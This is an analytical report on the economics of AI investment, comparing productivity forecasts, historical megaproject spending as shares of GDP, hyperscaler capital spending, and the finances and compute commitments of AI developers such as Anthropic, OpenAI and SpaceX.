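GATE suggests that the world invests far too little in AI, while the race model suggests that companies invest too much. The results differ because the race model compares spending with returns in the current market, while GATE's planner is paying to automate all human work. Companies could therefore be wasting a third of their money on rivalry even if the world as a whole should spend more.

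### The sceptical case

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, expects much smaller gains from AI. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses Hulten's theorem to estimate the gain to the whole economy as roughly the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on each. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would meaningfully affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and save about 14% on each. That would raise total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, by only about 0.66% over the decade.

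For the US economy in 2026, a gain of 0.66% is worth $215 billion a year. If the gain builds up evenly over ten years and then lasts forever, it is worth about $1.5 trillion today at a 10% discount rate. That would cover little more than three years of US spending on AI data centres and equipment at the early 2026 rate. If the rest of the world gained in proportion, the total would be $5.7 trillion. Developers that kept a tenth would have $570 billion to cover all their costs, which is enough for many training runs at $1 billion each but not for programmes that cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

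Acemoglu hasn't become more optimistic. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives his estimate as roughly 0.55% over the next decade. Other forecasts are far larger. *A new look at the economics of AI* (Walsh) contrasts Acemoglu's original estimate with a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise global GDP by 7% in ten years.

Anthropic estimates that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for failed tasks and bottlenecks, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). Even the adjusted range is more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate. One extra point a year for a decade would be worth about $22 trillion to the United States on the same assumptions. Anthropic sells AI, but its method also differs from Acemoglu's in an important way. He assumed that companies would find AI worth using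 for only about a quarter of the tasks it could do, while Anthropic assumed that AI is worth the cost for any task people already use Claude for.

Acemoglu's estimate of a quarter looks too low for a ten-year forecast, because it depends on the price of AI, which has fallen sharply. His 14% figure came from tools available by 2024. Hulten's theorem also works best for small changes, so it isn't suited to AI that could do half of all work. But he was estimating the effect of AI over the next decade, and a funder has to stay solvent through those years. If his numbers are right for the next few years, Davidson's loop would be slow to start, and investors might stop funding AI before it reached human level.

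### How far the assumptions decide the answer

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, partly because economists use different frameworks. GATE's settings allow the compute needed for full automation to range from 1e33 to 1e41 FLOP. Every setting also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all tasks, so running GATE can't provide evidence that it will. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts and warns that the numbers are unreliable.

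The models are more useful for testing whether an objection is strong enough to support its conclusion. Many economists doubt that AI will cause very fast growth because they expect the tasks it can't do to hold back the rest of the economy. Potlogea and Ho made this bottleneck worse in the GATE model by assuming that displaced workers never change jobs, and they also added investor uncertainty and weaker incentives for research. The simulated economy still grew 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks. A sceptic therefore needs to argue either that AI won't automate 40% of tasks soon, as Acemoglu does, or that the bottlenecks are tighter than in GATE.

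Companies' spending on AI can also be used to infer the economic gains they expect from it. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model in which planned investment makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises by 170%. Even in its moderate scenario, AI grows from about 3% to 8% of US GDP by 2030 and adds around 5% to output, far more than Acemoglu expects. Windfall Trust cautions that the implied boost is too high if companies are overspending to beat one another. If so, a government that used their budgets to judge what AI is worth would overspend too.

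## Past megaprojects and today's AI build-out as shares of GDP

Cotra based her cap of 1% of GDP on two US government projects, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* estimates that each cost 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. Private investors have at times put a far larger share of GDP into railways, and American companies are already spending about twice the 0.4% share on AI data centres.

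### What the state projects cost

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about 1% of one year's US GDP. An early estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The Congressional Research Service dates the peak in annual spending to 1946, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* dates it to 1944. 1944 is more likely, because the project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, which leaves only about $300 million for 1946.

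Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 years, equal to about 2.4% of US GDP in 1966, its peak year. Spending that year was $3.0 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP. Some lists give a higher peak share, such as the 0.7% in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, a comparison by the venture investor Tunguz. They probably count all of NASA, whose $4.5 billion budget in 1966 was about 0.6% of GDP.

The federal government paid for both projects, and at their peaks the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending and Apollo 2.2%. The 0.4% of GDP spent on each reflects what the project needed, so it is weak evidence of the most the government would have paid. States have spent much larger shares of GDP on wars. In 1814, while fighting Napoleon, the British government spent £107 million out of a GDP of about £300 million (Odlyzko 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*).

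The US energy research programme that followed the 1973 oil crisis may be a better guide than the Manhattan Project or Apollo to how a government would fund a technology with private customers. Its funding peaked at only 0.1% of GDP. The government was the customer for bombs and moon rockets, but new energy technologies had to compete on price. Oil became cheap again in the 1980s, and funding fell steadily.

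### What private investors paid for

In 1847, British investors put £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP, into building railways. That was half of all investment in the country and more than twice what Britain spent on its military. Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. From 1845 to 1850, railway investment totaled £158 million, about a quarter of one year's GDP. These shares are approximate because nobody measured GDP at the time and scholars reconstructed it later.

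American booms were smaller relative to the economy. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives averages of 2.4% of GDP a year for railways from 1865 to 1890, 1.1% for electrification from 1905 to 1925 and 0.8% for telecoms from 1996 to 2003. Tunguz puts the peak years higher, at 6% for railways and 1.2% for telecoms. The railway figure is hard to reconcile with *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (Ahamed, 2026), which puts the boom of the 1870s at 2% to 3%.

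Private companies paid for most of the electrification and telecoms investment. Ahamed describes the American railway boom as privately financed too, but Odlyzko points out that governments were heavily involved in financing railways everywhere except Britain, including in the United States.

Van Nieuwerburgh also puts spending on the interstate highways at 1.6% of GDP a year from 1956 to 1973, which looks too high for those roads alone. Odlyzko gives their total cost as $129 billion over 35 years, or around $450 billion in 2009 prices. Spread evenly, the latter comes to about $13 billion a year, roughly 0.3% of US GDP in the mid-1960s. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure probably includes other roads.

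The table applies each share to the 2026 economy. American GDP is about a quarter of GWP, so each share of GWP is about a quarter of the corresponding share of American GDP.

| Project | Who paid | Share of national GDP | Same share of US GDP in 2026 | Share of GWP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | US government | 0.4% | $130 billion | 0.1% |
| Apollo, peak year | US government | 0.4% | $130 billion | 0.1% |
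| US telecoms, yearly average | Companies | 0.8% | $260 billion | 0.2% |
| US electrification, yearly average | Mostly companies | 1.1% | $360 billion | 0.3% |
| US railways, yearly average | Investors, with government help | 2.4% | $780 billion | 0.6% |
| British railways, 1847 | Investors | 7.3% | $2.4 trillion | 1.9% |
| AI build-out in the US, early 2026 | Companies | 0.8% | $260 billion | 0.2% |
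| AI build-out in the US, projected yearly average for 2025–2032 | Companies and outside investors | 3.6% | $1.2 trillion | 0.9% |

### How much of today's spending is for AI

The 0.8% figure for early 2026 comes from *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, and covers data-centre construction, computers and networking equipment at American sites. All computing infrastructure, including what companies would have bought without AI, came to about 1.5% of GDP, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. The 1.4% quoted earlier for AI data centres is close to this wider total, so it overstates the AI part. With AI spending at 0.8% of GDP, the $1.5 trillion gain implied by Acemoglu's estimate would cover nearly six years of American spending instead of three.

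No official statistic separates AI computers from other computers, so Juniewicz extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment as a share of GDP to the present and attributes everything above the line to AI. Construction figures come from the Census Bureau. Epoch AI bases its networking estimate on the sales of Arista, which has 19% of the world market for data-centre Ethernet switches. Those sales imply a market of about $36 billion a year, and Epoch AI assigns 70% of it to the United States. Even if the networking estimate were wrong by half, the total would change by only about 0.04% of GDP, so the result depends mainly on the trend line for computers.

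In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that the longer that line is extrapolated, the more other changes distort it. If companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, the method undercounts AI spending. But its estimate is close to an independent figure from the newsletter Import AI, which reports American compute spending of $219 billion for 2025, about 0.7% of that year's GDP.

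Larger figures usually include more kinds of spending. Aldasoro and colleagues got 1% for mid-2025 by adding chip factories to data centres; data centres alone were about 0.5%. Capital spending by the five largest cloud companies equalled about 2% of US GDP in early 2026, according to The Overshoot, but this includes foreign data centres and spending unrelated to AI, and excludes data centres that the companies lease. Apricitas (2026) gets 3.5% by adding data centres, computers and software, but about 70% of that is software of every kind. All investment in information technology, the broadest total, was 5% in mid-2025.

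Imports explain another apparent disagreement. Most AI servers come from abroad, so they add much less to American output than they cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) finds a smaller effect on GDP growth than the investment figures suggest, and Apricitas puts the net contribution at only 0.3 percentage points of the 4.4% annualised growth in one quarter of 2025. The full cost is still the right figure for judging who can pay, because the buyer pays for a server wherever it was made. Comparisons with GWP need no adjustment for imports, because one country's imports are another's output.

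Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimate that companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. That is nearly 0.8% of GWP, four times the share Juniewicz finds for American AI sites. They overstate the purpose of this spending when they describe building transformative AI as its only goal, since Carpinelli and colleagues think that ordinary services such as web hosting and databases probably still bring in most of the big cloud companies' cloud revenue.

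### A projection of $10 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data-centre campus drawing 200 megawatts costs $8.2 billion:

- $2.2 billion for the buildings, at about $11 million a megawatt
- $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure, such as substations and grid connections
- $5.6 billion for computers and other equipment

Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the power, leaving 167 megawatts for computers. That is enough for about 1,170 racks, each with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At around $4 million each, the racks account for $4.7 billion of the equipment cost. Five such campuses would total a gigawatt and cost $41 billion. Jensen Huang's estimate of $50 billion is about a fifth higher, a small difference for estimates of this kind.

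The national projection multiplies that cost, $41 billion per gigawatt, by the capacity developers are building or plan to build. Van Nieuwerburgh expects American developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, for $7.5 trillion. Work done by then on another 118 gigawatts, due to open later, brings the total to $10.3 trillion. Spread over 2025 to 2032, this is 3.63% of GDP a year.

In a draft from March, Van Nieuwerburgh's figure was 2.8%, based on 200 gigawatts and no spending on later projects. The capacity due by 2032 has since fallen and the price of a campus has stayed the same, but the estimate rose because it now includes money spent before 2033 on data centres that will open afterwards. Counting this spending is reasonable for measuring yearly investment, but it makes the total depend on more distant plans.

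The 0.8% and 3.6% figures differ mostly because the first counts money spent and the second counts money that developers may spend. Power infrastructure makes up only 5% of the cost of a campus, so leaving it out changes little. If the build-out takes about 1% of GDP in each of 2025 and 2026, it would have to average 4.5% over the following six years to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6%. The power demand alone makes this doubtful. According to the paper, a 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. At that rate, 183 gigawatts would match the use of 155 million households, more than the country has.

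Van Nieuwerburgh concludes that the AI build-out would be larger relative to the economy than the major American infrastructure booms. This holds if developers carry out their plans and the booms are measured by their yearly averages. British railway investment in its peak year would still be twice as large relative to the economy. At current spending, the AI boom is about the size of the telecoms boom. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues also found it unexceptional, with investment rising only half as much as in the dot-com boom and less than a fifth as much as in Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s.

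### Comparing a bomb, a railway and a training run

All these precedents are closest to build cost, most clearly the Manhattan Project. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates that 73% of the money went on plant and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Most of the rest went to the factories that made uranium and plutonium, which could go on supplying material for more weapons. The equivalent of run cost would be the cost of making one more bomb, which Wellerstein says nobody really kept track of. Comparing the cost of one training run with 0.4% of GDP therefore compares a run cost with something closer to a build cost.

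If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips of the kind in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, the chips and their share of the buildings and power would cost about $10 billion. That is 0.03% of US GDP, or 4% of what companies now spend on American AI data centres in a year. The training run itself cost roughly a tenth as much, and the hardware can serve users or run experiments afterwards.

The AI build-out also brings in revenue, as the railways did. Investors put 7% of GDP into railways because they expected a profit, while Apollo brought in no revenue and had to compete for tax money every year. This seems to be the main reason private booms have grown larger than state projects in peacetime. But the Bank for International Settlements warned in June that canals, railways and the internet had all attracted more investment than near-term returns justified, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical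 warning* (2026).

British railway revenue per mile fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848 as new lines opened faster than traffic grew. Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, once worth £120, had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849. Investors kept paying after they had lost their enthusiasm, because an unfinished line would earn nothing. Spending on the AI build-out could likewise keep rising as a share of GDP for a year or two after investors turned pessimistic.

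Six years of railway investment gave Britain a network that it used for generations. Spending the same share of GDP on chips would need repeating, because about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is equipment that loses value within a few years, and owners have to keep replacing it to maintain their capacity.

### Is 1% of GDP a ceiling?

One percent of GDP is too low as a limit on what an industry can invest. Railway investment exceeded it in both countries, electrification averaged slightly more than 1% for two decades, and AI investment is already close to it. But those totals combine the spending of many companies, while one developer usually pays for a training run.

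Single projects have stayed much smaller. According to Odlyzko, the London and Birmingham Railway, one of Britain's main lines, cost private investors about 1% of a year's GDP, spread over five years of construction. The Panama Canal, which he calls the largest transport project in American history relative to the economy, cost the federal government 1% of GDP in total. The Manhattan Project also cost about 1%, and Apollo cost 2.4%. Cotra's cap is 5% of a year's GDP for the whole project, about twice Apollo's share. That is generous for a government in peacetime, though war spending shows that a government that feels threatened could spend much more.

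Her cap on the final run is higher still once the hardware is included. The machines for a three-month run cost about twelve times as much as the run itself, so a run costing 1% of US GDP would need hardware worth 12% of GDP. That is $3.9 trillion today, or fifteen years of AI-related investment at the early 2026 rate. If US GDP grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, the hardware for such a run in 2032 would cost about $5.2 trillion, half the total in Van Nieuwerburgh's projection. A nine-month run at the same cost would need hardware worth between 4% and 5% of GDP, because it would use up nearly three times as large a share of the machines' value.

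Owners would not have to justify buying that hardware by one training run alone, since they could rent it out or use it to serve users for the rest of its life. An industry that already had trillions of dollars of chips could use a large share of them for a single run for a few months, and the cost would be mostly lost revenue. A government with no chips would first have to buy them or take over someone else's.

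## Which companies could pay

To train a model, a company needs enough money and enough chips. Some companies could pay for more chips than they have, and others have promised many of their chips to customers. For each company, we ask whether its cash and a year's operating cash flow would cover the cost of the run, whether it could borrow or raise the rest, and whether it could get the chips. Operating cash flow is what a business collects from customers minus its running costs, before it buys equipment.

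At $2.95 per H100-hour, a $1 billion training run uses 339 million H100-hours, or 141,000 H100s running for a hundred days. The table compares four sizes of run with the world's supply of AI chips, which should be equivalent to about 39 million H100s in January 2027.

| Run cost | H100s for a 100-day run | Share of world supply | H100s for a nine-month run | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
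| $1 billion | 141,000 | 0.4% | 52,000 | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 1.4 million | 4% | 520,000 | 1.3% |
| $100 billion | 14 million | 36% | 5.2 million | 13% |
| $1 trillion | 141 million | 360% | 52 million | 130% |

Nobody could spend $1 trillion on a training run at today's prices, because using every AI chip in the world for nine months would cost only about $750 billion. A buyer could spend $1 trillion by bidding up chip prices, but wouldn't get any more training for it.

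| Company | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Has the money, but would tie up a large part of its chips | No |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | Yes | Yes | Only by borrowing or building less, and with a large part of their chips | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, with a whole quarter's compute | Has the cash but not the chips | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with a fifth of its 2026 compute budget | Only with new money and more chips | No |
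| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Yes | Yes, with nearly all of its largest data centre | Only with new money and more chips | No |
| Largest Chinese technology companies | Yes | Probably have the money, but may lack the chips | No | No |
| Start-ups such as Moonshot | Possibly, with investors' help | Unlikely | No | No |

Chips should stop being the main obstacle to a $100 billion training run by about 2030. If the world's chip supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and compute per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a hundred-day run at that price would need 8% of the world's chips in January 2030, down from 36% now. It would also perform about 3.3 times as much computation as one at the same price today.

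### The hyperscalers

Hyperscalers are the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres. In the first nine months of 2026, five hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, mostly AI data centres, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that their capital expenditure (capex) had never before exceeded their operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. Ehsan's figures for dividends and share buybacks imply that in the same months of 2025, capex was about $280 billion and operating cash flow was about $420 billion. Capex has roughly doubled in a year, while operating cash flow has grown by less than 30%.

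The spending plans in the next table come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the third-quarter results come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex.

| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Revenue, third quarter | Growth in that revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | $46 billion (cloud only) | 39% |
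| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | $30.7 billion (cloud only) | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion | $33.2 billion (Azure cloud only) | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | $64.6 billion (whole company) | 26% |

A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable. Accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, which Alphabet puts at six years, so most of the cost of this year's purchases will reduce profits in later years. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the quarter when Alphabet's free cash flow was negative. One-off items also affected that quarter, including a $5.2 billion EU fine.

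Once a company's capital spending exceeds its operating cash flow, it has to fund dividends and any further building from savings, borrowing or selling new shares. The five companies cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from selling shares and $29 billion from debt, and Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017. Investors now have more say over how fast these companies build, and they have been using it. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after its results, and Meta's fell 7% even though its revenue beat forecasts (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

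Capex will probably rise much further in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce, a market research firm, expects nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. Those sums are 0.7% and 1.2% of 2026 GWP. The nine are the five American companies plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027, while 王 reports that the industry expects $1.3 trillion from the largest American companies.

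We can roughly estimate next year's shortfall by scaling the five companies' nine-month figures to a full year. If capex then rises 60%, as TrendForce expects for its nine companies, and operating cash flow grows at this year's rate, the five will spend about $250 billion more than they take in. 王 reports that S&P, the credit rating agency, expects six hyperscalers (the same five and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

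Even so, these companies can easily afford today's training runs. A $1 billion run costs about as much cash as Microsoft's operations generate in a day and a half. A $100 billion run would take about five months of that cash, if Microsoft stopped spending it on construction.

The harder problem is that these companies have already sold much of their future computing capacity. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted commercial revenue that it hasn't yet recorded, much of which it can earn only by providing cloud services. If it took chips away from customers for a very large training run, it would lose revenue and might break contracts. The companies also can't always buy more capacity quickly, even if they have the money. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned in the third quarter because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

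### Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus, which it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, gives the most detailed account of an AI developer's finances. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but $72.4 billion of that came from notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and the company had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules, although it didn't pay out that money. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

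Anthropic had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss mainly to expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Anthropic is therefore close to covering its costs, including training.

Most of Anthropic's cash has come from investors. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion before the November share sale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $131 billion, probably by including other investments. The sale brought in $91.6 billion, and seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately (Anthropic, 2026). Added to the $122 billion, that makes about $240 billion before fees and any spending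 since.

Investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic stock, above the $70 to $78 range in the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that people had earlier expected $2 trillion.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more money than it has. Published totals for its commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion because they come from different filings and count different things.

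| Source of the total | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft, reported in late September | $518 billion | Agreements with six partners, including some that Anthropic can cancel |
| Prospectus of 26 October, as counted by Tully | $630 billion | Seven large contracts |
| Same prospectus, as counted by Mowshowitz | About $800 billion | Compute commitments |
| Amendment of 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
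| Amendment of 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same categories, updated |

The October prospectus left the overall total blank, according to Rijo, so readers had to add up the contracts themselves. This explains how Tully and Mowshowitz got such different answers from the same document.

New deals with the three big cloud companies explain only about $24 billion of the $377 billion increase between the September draft and the 2 November amendment. In the draft, Anthropic owed Google at least $111.1 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31.4 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). By November, it owed them $121.3 billion, $110 billion and $44.9 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The rest of the increase must come from other contracts that Anthropic signed later or that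 the $518 billion left out.

AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from agreements that someone can still end or that depend on conditions, so the amount Anthropic must pay is about $680 billion. Under one such agreement, described in SpaceX's prospectus (quoted by Willison, 2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. At full price, Anthropic is therefore never committed to more than about $4 billion at a time.

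The payments also stretch over nearly twenty years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, expects commitments of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and has the rest spread from 2031 to 2045. The average until the end of 2030 is about $106 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. If Anthropic had no revenue and paid no staff, its cash would cover these commitments for a little over two years.

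Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly, since many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Dario Amodei has said that the company plans its commitments around growth near the tenth percentile of what it expects, so it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

Anthropic could pay for a $10 billion run from cash, but the run would use as much computing as the company bought in the third quarter. A $100 billion run would cost more than all of the company's commitments due in the next twelve months. Anthropic has enough cash for a run of that size, but it couldn't get the chips in time, and the run would leave little for serving its customers.

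### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI is harder to assess because it hasn't published a prospectus. It submitted one confidentially in June and said that a public listing "may be a while" away, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). In March it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Even without revenue, that would pay for almost two and a half years of compute at the $50 billion a year that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI is now seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion from private investors, less than it previously wanted but well above March's.

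OpenAI could therefore afford a $10 billion run. A $100 billion run would cost twice its compute budget for the year, and investors would have to supply most of the money before seeing the model.

SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The company owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and has more of its own hardware than most developers. Its Colossus 2 data centre has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, just enough to complete a $10 billion training run in a hundred days. But SpaceX rents some of the capacity at its Colossus sites to Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, for $15 billion a year. It would lose at least part of that income if it took the chips back for its own run.

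### How a developer uses chips it hasn't bought

Anthropic spent $482 million on capital expenditure in the first half of 2026, less than its compute bill for five days of the third quarter. Other companies buy most of the chips and buildings it uses, and Anthropic pays them over the life of the equipment. A developer can therefore train on hardware worth many times the cost of the run without raising the money to build it, but it has to convince the hardware's owner, and the owner's lenders, that it will keep paying.

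The simplest arrangement is a cloud contract, in which a large cloud company buys the equipment and takes much of the risk, since it has to find another customer if the first one leaves. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon reduce that risk by requiring Anthropic to pay a minimum sum even if it uses less computing than planned.

Hyperscalers also use outside investors' money. Meta owns 20% of the projects that are building Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana, and another site in Texas. Fitzgerald puts their expected cost at $41 billion, of which Meta has committed to invest $8.2 billion, leaving $32.8 billion for its partners. Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029.

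In a joint venture like this, the partners pay for construction because the future tenant has promised them rent. Meta gets the use of $41 billion of facilities for $8.2 billion up front, which leaves it more cash for other things. But its rent has to cover the partners' costs and profit, so it will probably pay more in total than if it had built the sites alone.

The $41 billion probably covers buildings and power rather than chips, since Epoch AI expects Hyperion alone to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. If so, Meta still has to buy or lease the chips, which cost more. It had over $82 billion in cash and securities in October, Phillips reports, and is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise more without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

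Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks or public bond markets, can also pay for the chips. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $36 billion of debt for a company that exists only to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes two layers of senior notes, of $6 billion and $25 billion, which get paid first, and a third layer of $4.5 billion in riskier notes.

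Old AI chips may be worth very little, which would normally worry a lender. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, has therefore agreed to cover some of the senior lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for too little. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts the guaranteed part at $29 billion. The lenders are relying largely on Broadcom's credit, which is how a young company can get so much hardware on acceptable terms.

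The leasing company owes the debt, so it may not appear as borrowing on Anthropic's balance sheet. Forkast puts such debt at $71 billion, about twice the amount of this deal, apparently because it includes a second deal that was still preliminary. Anthropic's obligations for equipment leases connected with Broadcom total $161.2 billion in the September draft, and neither side can cancel the leases unless the other defaults.

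All these arrangements let a developer use more hardware than it otherwise could, by replacing one large payment with many smaller ones. The developer often has to keep making these payments after the hardware has become outdated.

### If lenders pull back

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that AI companies were raising money in "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" ways. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from financially strong companies. AI companies, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, are borrowing more than the British government, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

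The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. The total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as borrowing, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of purchase commitments in October, largely for equipment and energy it hasn't yet received.

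Anthropic's private share sale is an example of what the Bank calls circular. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all bought shares in Anthropic, which buys their chips or cloud services. If Anthropic ran into trouble, they would lose both sales and the value of their Anthropic shares. Lenders might then become more cautious about all of them at once.

A fall in lending would most affect the companies that rely most on borrowing. This year, the five big hyperscalers could have covered their capex from operating cash flow by cutting capex 2.5%, or about 12% if they also kept paying dividends and buying back shares. On the rough projection for 2027, the cut would be more than a fifth. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England expected about half of AI infrastructure spending over the following years to come from outside sources, mostly debt.

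Joint ventures and chip-leasing companies would have to stop sooner, because they have little income until their customers start paying rent. Developers would then get less capacity than planned, or get it later. Anthropic could have plenty of cash but not enough data centres.

Chips already in use would keep running, however. If weaker companies gave up their contracts, the price of renting chips would fall, and a developer with cash could train more cheaply. Training runs costing $1 billion or even $10 billion would probably continue through a credit crisis, but $100 billion runs would be much more likely to be delayed, because they depend on data centres that nobody has built yet.

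Developers could replace some of the lending by selling shares, but investors often become cautious about shares and debt at the same time. It is mildly reassuring that Anthropic raised its $118 billion in November during a week when companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value. Prices then partly recovered, so a longer fall would be a better test of whether developers can keep raising money on that scale.

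### The price of following

China's largest technology companies can pay for AI from older businesses such as online shopping, games and advertising. If TrendForce counts capital spending the way the American companies do, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the American company Oracle will together spend about $220 billion to $240 billion in 2026. That is an average of less than $50 billion each, about a third of what Meta plans to spend. American export controls also limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so a company with enough money for a training run could still be unable to do it in China.

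Smaller Chinese developers need a backer. The hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek and paid for its early models, while Moonshot has raised money from investors including Alibaba. Neither developer could fund a programme the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's from its own sales, but their models have stayed surprisingly close to the frontier.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Moonshot has published the model's weights (parameters), so anyone can download and run it. Raschka put the best American model with public weights, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

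The gap may be wider than three months in some kinds of work. In October, Epoch AI estimated that models with public weights were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, though that was a week before K3.1 Pro came out. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that developers keep to themselves, such as Anthropic's strongest.

A three-month delay alone doesn't make a training run much cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls 4.5-fold a year, a run that costs the leader $1 billion will cost about $690 million three months later and $470 million after six months. Many companies that couldn't afford $1 billion couldn't afford $470 million either.

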